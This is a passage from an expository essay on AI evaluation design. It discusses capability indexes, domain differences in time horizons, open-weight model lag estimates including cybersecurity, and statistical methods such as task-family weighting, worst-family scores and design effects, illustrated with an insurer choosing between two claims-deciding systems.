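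The second explanation is clearly right at least some of the time for systems built differently from today's general language models. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may have a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field. The index measures agreement among general-purpose models, and most of the evidence for a common factor comes from them.

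### Similar trends at very different levels

METR's time horizons can differ widely between domains even when models improve in both. On METR's original tasks, mostly software and research, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other fields. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR reports that it found similar exponential growth in those fields but different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

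In preliminary figures for the comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen are about 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics contests and scientific questions. A factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, so computer use is almost four years behind if both horizons double every seven months, and more than two years behind if they double every four. The two horizons would still be perfectly correlated over time. Someone who extrapolated from software to computer use would get the direction and speed of progress right but expect any particular achievement years too early.

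A formula with a single difficulty can describe this gap only after someone has tested models in both domains. Ho and colleagues estimate difficulties entirely from models' scores, so a new benchmark has no D until someone has tested models on it. They also warn that their fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well enough on them to determine the curve.

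Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to rate tasks without using models' scores. They define 18 scales, each with written criteria for how much a task demands of one kind of ability. Raters can apply the criteria to any test question, and the ratings don't depend on which models or benchmarks are available. The researchers compare a task's demands with a model's ability on each scale. They also train an "assessor", a program that predicts from the ratings whether the model will succeed. They report that its predictions are highly accurate on both familiar and new tasks and benchmarks.

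Suppose two legal questions are equally hard on average, but one needs specialist knowledge and little reasoning, while the other needs the reverse. A single-factor model predicts that a given system will do equally well on both. If knowledge and reasoning have separate scales, a system that reasons well but knows little law should do better on the second.

This seems a better basis for predictions about unfamiliar tasks, because the ratings describe what a task involves and don't require all difficulty to be of one kind. But the predictions still depend on a distribution of tasks. The assessor is trained on models' results on some set of tasks, and it can miss a demand that was rare in that set or that none of the 18 scales covers.

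### How far behind are open-weight models?

The choice of tasks can change estimates of how far open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis to find the first publicly available closed model that matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

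Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag in cybersecurity is about twice as long. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI for that field in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

The difference between three months and six or seven comes partly from the fields and partly from how and when the estimates were made. The estimates use different indexes, and Epoch AI made its estimate before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. An estimate of this kind also grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later.

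Other comparisons keep more things constant. In an analysis published in May, Epoch AI estimated the average lag on its general index from January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 in July on narrow cybersecurity tasks and on "ranges", simulated networks that take a long series of steps to attack. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, the open-weight model matched a closed model from June on three new ranges. *How far behind are open models?* applies one method to nine benchmarks with public data and eight with private data.

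| What stays the same | Lag on one set of tasks | Lag on another |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's family of indexes | general: 4 months | cybersecurity: 6–7 months |
| The model GLM-5.2, tested by AISI | narrow cyber tasks: 4 months | long cyber ranges: 7 months |
| The model Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release of its weights | Raschka's general index: 2 months | AISI's new ranges: 4–5 months |
| The method of *How far behind are open models?* | public benchmarks: 4–6 months | private benchmarks: 8–10 months |

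The lag was longer in cybersecurity than on a general index in both comparisons, including the one that used a single model. Three months is therefore too short an estimate of how long it will be before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. A single figure for cybersecurity would also be misleading, because the lag in the second row nearly doubled between short and long tasks.

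The last row may mean that developers of open-weight models have fitted them more closely to public tests. It could also mean that the private benchmarks cover different skills.

The general ECI couldn't have revealed the longer lag in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index's pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and that Epoch AI had to add 34 to build the cybersecurity version. Applying a general index to an untested field requires assuming that the field follows the common factor.

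### Using the factor to fill in a missing score

In an earlier example, a system scored 0.90 on a benchmark, and 30% of the target tasks came from a family that the benchmark lacked. Its target score could be from 0.63 to 0.93. A common factor can narrow this range if other models have been tested on the missing family. Suppose the fitted curve predicts a score of 0.70 on that family, and such predictions have usually been within 0.15 of the actual score. The target score is then probably between 0.795 and 0.885.

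That margin of 0.15 has to be estimated from models like the one in question. Prediction errors for general language models are a poor guide to the likely error for a specialised system, and a high R² across six years of models doesn't mean the margin is small enough to choose between two released last month. If nobody has tested comparable models on the missing family, its difficulty is unknown and the range stays at 0.63 to 0.93.

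## How to design an evaluation that shows the dependence

The surest way to narrow that range is to test the missing family. Evaluators have to plan for this, because a finished benchmark often lacks the tasks that would show how much its score depends on the choice of tasks. Many benchmark developers give such questions little attention. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% offered evidence that they measure what they claim to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

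Suppose an insurance company is choosing between two systems that decide claims, Ash and Birch. Each task is one claim file, and a system succeeds if it reaches the same decision as a panel of experienced staff.

### State the target and its weights

The company should first write down its target distribution and what that leaves out, for example "claims from private customers next year, excluding suspected fraud". It then lists the task families, such as travel, home and car claims, and weights them by their share of last year's caseload. It draws files at random within each family so that staff can't pick the tidy ones.

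*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also starts by asking evaluators to define precisely and in advance what they are measuring, and to acknowledge what they exclude. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union. The guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so evaluators need other sources to help them decide what claims a score supports.

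A list of families can also prevent arguments about definitions. *Measuring what Matters* found that 78.2% of benchmarks define the ability they measure, but almost half of these definitions are contested. Two people who disagree about what "reasoning" means can still agree on whether a file is a home insurance claim.

The weights will often be uncertain, so it helps to try several sets. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives 40% of the weight to GSM8K, 30% to the easier levels of MATH, 20% to science questions and 10% to a test of truthfulness. It also repeats the calculation with equal weights and other alternatives, and the preferred combination of model and settings depends on the weights.

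### Keep whole families out of development

Testing a system on new files from familiar kinds of claim shows whether it has learned those kinds. To find out how it handles an unfamiliar kind, the company has to keep all files of that kind away from the developers, who might otherwise use them to train the system, write prompts, choose tools or tune hyperparameters.

A 2020 competition on ProcGen, the set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, worked this way. The organisers built four extra games for the final test (*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). The ARC Prize Foundation goes further in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a benchmark of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. It has 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the two groups share few mechanics.

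Two families with different names may still be nearly the same. ARC-AGI-3 treats two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. An evaluator could apply the same idea to claims by checking whether one set of written instructions for two kinds of claim is almost as short as instructions for one kind.

The foundation also hired researchers to write agent programs using only three of the public games, then tried these programs on the others. On a variant of one game, the model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without an agent program and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0.0% either way. A score on one game can therefore be very misleading, but the foundation quotes only these two extremes, so we can't tell how often the programs helped.

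### Fix the budget and the rules for adapting

The AlgoPerf results showed why each method needs a stated tuning budget. An evaluator also has to decide whether a system may adapt during the test by changing its weights, searching the web, using tools, or carrying information from one step to the next.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the rule about memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for a newer model both under the standard rules, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and under an alternative where the software also preserves its earlier reasoning.

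| Reasoning effort | Chosen notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

Raising the effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points when the model has only its notes, but almost nothing when it has its earlier reasoning. The right-hand column is the relevant one for someone who will use the model with its memory on. The left-hand column is a reasonable guide to how the model does when it has to rely on its own notes. It would be a mistake to compare two companies' models under different rules.

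*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) clearly states the rules its system ran under. The system had no internet access and trained no weights on the test games. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 using four graphics processors of a named type for twelve hours, and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 using one larger processor for nine hours.

### Change one property at a time

If the company tests Ash on short travel claims and then on long, badly scanned farm claims, a drop in its score could come from the length, the scanning or the subject. The company should instead keep the subject and scan quality the same and test files of 5, 10, 20 and 40 pages. It can then vary only the scan quality, and then only the kind of claim. Testing several lengths and scan qualities shows whether performance declines gradually or drops sharply at some point. A few files that are both long and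 badly scanned are also worth including, because two changes together can lower the score more than the separate results suggest.

When an evaluation compares two sets of tasks, other conditions can easily change too. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that its system scored 76.11% on the public puzzles and 72.9% on a private set. But the private run used a mode of OpenAI's service that disables tool calls, and the service was unstable at the time. The gap of about three points is therefore weak evidence about whether the private puzzles were harder for the system.

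*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) kept many more conditions constant. The researchers built new test sets for SQuAD, a benchmark in which systems answer questions about a Wikipedia passage by picking out words from it. They took passages from four sources, used nearly the same procedure for each, and tested more than 100 models. On new Wikipedia passages, scores differed from the original scores by an average of only 1.5 points out of 100. The drops on newspaper articles, Reddit posts and product reviews were mostly larger, and the researchers could attribute them to the text.

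### Separate novelty from difficulty

Reddit posts might simply be harder to understand than Wikipedia. To check, the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each test set themselves.

| Source of the passages | Average drop for models | Average drop for people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 11.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 17.4 | 3.0 | 14.4 |

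If the drop for people is a fair measure of added difficulty, that difficulty explains less than a quarter of the models' drop, and the rest comes from their lack of training on such text. But people aren't a neutral baseline, because the participants had presumably read plenty of newspapers and online reviews and so were already familiar with the kinds of text that were new to the models. The models are also from 2020 or earlier, so the experiment is now more useful as a design than as evidence about current systems.

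An evaluator can also match tasks for difficulty before the test, by choosing unfamiliar tasks that people solve as often as familiar ones. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't do this. Its private games are meant to be unlike the public ones, but they are also much harder for people, so a lower private score could come from either the unfamiliarity or the difficulty. The scoring partly corrects for difficulty by comparing the number of actions a system takes with the number a good human player took. A system that takes twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. Comparing public and private games that took people the same number of actions would better separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty.

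Matching tasks by difficulty can go wrong if the measure of difficulty is noisy. Suppose people solve every familiar task 80% of the time. In a pool of new tasks, half have the same success rate and the other half have a rate of 50%. The evaluator gives each new task to five people and keeps those that exactly four of them solve. About 28% of the tasks kept are the harder kind, selected by chance, so the true average success rate for the selected tasks is only 72%, even though they appear to match the familiar ones at 80%.

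*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the photographs in the recreated ImageNet test set were harder than the originals, even though the team that built it had matched old and new photographs by how often people confirmed the label. That team had measured confirmation rates of 71% for the old photographs and 73% for the new ones. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 people, the rates were 85.2% and 80.7%. After correcting for this, they attributed all but 3.6 points of the models' 11.7-point drop in accuracy to the matching. The remedy is to measure difficulty again, with new people, after the tasks have been selected.

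Asking experts to label the difficulty is cheaper but less reliable. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, analysed 22 language models on a set of hard science questions. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. If different things are hard for people and models, matching tasks on human performance won't make them equally hard for models either. Where training is affordable, a better baseline is a model trained on both kinds of task, as in the experiment with small and large ARC grids.

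### Report each family before any average

Readers can calculate any average they want from a table of families, but they can't recover the families from an average. *How Much Weight Can Your LLM Bench?* (2026), which tests whether agents can read and edit a model's weights, therefore reports its overall index for each family as well. For tasks that can be guessed, it also rescales the scores to

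100 · max(0, (q − b) / (1 − b)),

where q is the quality of the answer and b is what guessing achieves. On four-choice questions, where b is 0.25, answering 70% correctly gives a score of 60. Without a correction of this kind, a family of multiple-choice questions looks easier than a family of open questions that demands the same skill.

The company has these results for its two candidates:

| | Travel | Home | Car | Plain mean | Mean weighted by caseload | Worst family |
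|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of caseload | 10% | 50% | 40% | | | |
| Ash | 90% | 60% | 60% | 70% | 63% | 60% |
| Birch | 50% | 75% | 70% | 65% | 70.5% | 50% |

Ash has a higher plain mean and a higher worst-family score, but Birch would decide more of the company's claims correctly. If the company trusts its caseload figures and cares about the total number of correct decisions, it should choose Birch. The plain mean is unsuitable for that choice because it gives travel claims a third of the weight, whatever their share of the caseload.

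A worst-family score makes sense when nobody can predict the weights, or when good results for one group of people don't make up for bad results for another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, typically uses the average when the test domains are entirely new and the worst domain when only the proportions of the domains change. In one example, a model classifies land use from satellite images. Its accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, a gap that an average dominated by images from the Americas would hide.

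The difference can be much larger. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting people's income after a shift in the data. Ordinary training had an accuracy of 55% on average and 8% for the worst group. Training to reduce the worst group's error raised these figures to 70% and 56%. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) developed this method for neural networks.

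The worst-family score depends on how the evaluator divides the tasks into families. It can also depend on the mix of tasks within a family, which the score doesn't show. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), one method had a high worst-group accuracy on photographs of birds, but that accuracy fell by about 35% when the mix of species within the smallest group changed.

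Chance also biases the score downwards. Suppose a system has a true success rate of 70% in all ten families, and the evaluator tests 50 tasks from each. The lowest of the ten results will average about 60%, because picking the lowest result tends to pick a family that scored below its true rate by chance. The bias grows with the number of families. An evaluator can avoid it by using half of each family's tasks to find the weakest family and the other half to score it.

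### Count families as well as tasks

Tasks from the same family tend to have similar results, so each additional one tells us less than a task from a new family would. Let m be the number of tasks per family and ρ the correlation between results within a family. Compared with independent tasks, the variance of the mean is larger by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which statisticians call the design effect. With 10 families of 50 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 500 tasks therefore carry as much information as 500/10.8, or about 46, independent ones.

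| Design | Total tasks | Design effect | Equivalent independent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 families of 50 | 500 | 10.8 | 46 |
| 10 families of 500 | 5,000 | 100.8 | 50 |
| 20 families of 25 | 500 | 5.8 | 86 |
| 50 families of 10 | 500 | 2.8 | 179 |

Ten times as many tasks from the same ten families add almost nothing. Spreading the original 500 over 50 families nearly quadruples the information.

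Standard errors in published results can be much too small if they ignore the correlation between related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculates clustered standard errors, which allow for this correlation, on three benchmarks. DROP has 9,622 reading questions but only 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which translates 250 arithmetic problems into ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only about three questions per passage.

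With families of equal size, the calculation needs no special software. Suppose a larger insurer handles 200 kinds of claim. It draws ten at random and tests Ash on 50 files of each, with these results: 94%, 90%, 88%, 84%, 80%, 72%, 62%, 54%, 42% and 34%. The mean is 70%. Treating the 500 files as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±4 points. But the ten averages have a standard deviation of 21 points, so the standard error of their mean is 21/√10, or 6.7 points. With only ten families, the multiplier is 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is ±15 points.

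The wide interval applies if the insurer wants to know about all 200 kinds. If it handles only these ten, in equal numbers, there is no uncertainty about which kinds it will meet, and the interval for new files is about ±4 points. NIST makes a similar distinction between "benchmark accuracy", which covers only the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy", which covers the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second, and it is seldom clear which one a report gives.

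What the plain mean estimates also depends on how the insurer draws the ten kinds. If every kind is equally likely to be drawn, the plain mean estimates an average in which a rare kind counts as much as a common one. If each kind's chance is proportional to its share of the caseload, the plain mean estimates the share of all claims that Ash would get right, with no further weighting.

To compare two systems, an evaluator should test both on the same tasks and analyse the difference in each task family. Families that are hard for one system are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation cancels out. If each system has a standard error of 6.7 points and their family averages have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, compared with 9.5 if the evaluator ignores the pairing. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library that handles both pairing and clustering.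 Running the same tasks repeatedly is less useful, because it averages out a system's inconsistency but doesn't add any families.

### Generated tasks and narrow generators

A program can generate as many tasks as an evaluation needs. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, used ProcGen to measure how many training levels an agent needs before it can handle new levels of the same game. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they hadn't seen. With few training levels, the agents did much better on those levels than on new ones in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved the score on the training levels.

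In another experiment, the agents always met the training levels in the same order, much as in older benchmarks based on Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, which a test on the fixed order alone could not have shown.

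But a generator is a narrow distribution. An agent with no gap between training and test performance after 10,000 levels of a maze game can solve that program's mazes, but it may fail at another game. For claims about new games, ProcGen provides a sample of 16, however many levels it generates. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds that with a purely random generator, the evaluator can vary little except the number of training levels. A generator with separate controls for properties such as size and colour allows the graded tests described above.

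Developers can also generate training tasks that resemble a benchmark's. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that this has undermined the two earlier ARC benchmarks, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles hardly needs to adapt to new ones. It cites reasoning in which Gemini 3 translated numbers into the colours ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. That is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC data, but it doesn't show how many synthetic puzzles the model had trained on.

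Evaluators can have different people write several task generators, then reserve one solely for the final test. They can also check whether the test tasks overlap with public ones. *Continual-ARC* (2026) wrote a solver for each of its new private rules, ran every solver on all 1,920 public ARC puzzles, and dropped six rules that matched existing puzzles.

### Cost, secrecy and targets that nobody can list

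All this can be expensive. In the GPT-6 Astra results above, a single run cost between $17,000 and $48,000. Building a new family also costs more than adding a task to an existing one, since someone has to collect the material and check the answers. If a new family costs F and each task within it costs t, the most informative number of tasks per family for a given budget is

m = √((F/t) · (1 − ρ)/ρ).

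With F equal to the cost of 100 tasks and ρ = 0.2, this is √(100 × 4) = 20. Twelve families of 20 tasks use fewer than half as many tasks as ten families of 50, cost slightly less, and give slightly more information. Cheap measurements can also help. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) develops a way to estimate scores weighted for a particular use from such measurements.

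Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data, but outsiders can't check them for errors and shortcuts. Reading the logs revealed such problems in most of CORE-Bench's tasks. Some organisations hold the data themselves and test other people's systems on it. *Continual-ARC* runs each submitter's code on its private rules, so the rules never reach the submitter's machine. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported in August that NIST had started a programme of this kind for models that analyse images.

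Evaluators can keep the tasks secret and still publish the task families, their weights, the sampling rules, the results by family and a few example tasks from each family. Another team could then draw its own tasks by the same rules and check whether its results fall within the stated intervals. This is more useful than repeating the original run because it tests the claim about the distribution. The first team can release its tasks once it stops using them.

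For some systems, the target tasks seem impossible to list. People ask a general assistant for almost anything, and nobody knows what they will ask next year. An evaluator can start with records of past use, but these contain mostly requests that people already thought the assistant could handle, and a better assistant will attract different ones.

An evaluator can at least estimate the share of requests that fit none of the listed families and report the overall score as a range, as in the earlier example with a missing family. If that range is too wide to be useful, the evaluator next needs to find out what those requests are.

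Designers can also define a target by a rule. ARC-AGI-3 accepts games that use only basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry, contain no language, and are solvable by at least two of ten people who have never seen them. The rule clearly specifies what belongs in the target without listing every game, but it doesn't supply weights, so the mix depends on which games the designers happened to think of.

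### A narrow claim and a broad claim

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) is a good example of a restrained conclusion. Its agents came close to a perfect score on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, but the paper concludes only that agents have saturated the public set, and notes that the newer models may have encountered those games in training.

A cautious report can still make broad claims if the design supports them. In the larger insurer's test, suppose that Ash's developers had used no insurance claims, and that each kind of claim was selected with a probability proportional to last year's caseload. Ash had one fixed prompt and 30 minutes per file, with no web access and no memory of earlier files. Of its ten averages, the lowest was for farm machinery and the highest for lost luggage.

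A narrow claim would be "Under these conditions, Ash agreed with our panel on 70% of 500 files from ten kinds of claim. Agreement ranged from 34% for farm machinery to 94% for lost luggage. On new files drawn equally from the same ten kinds, we expect it to agree on 66% to 74%."

A broad claim would be "Under these conditions, we expect Ash to agree with our panel on 55% to 85% of our claims next year, across all 200 kinds, if the mix of claims and the files themselves stay much as they were last year. Its score on any single kind we haven't tested could be far outside that range."
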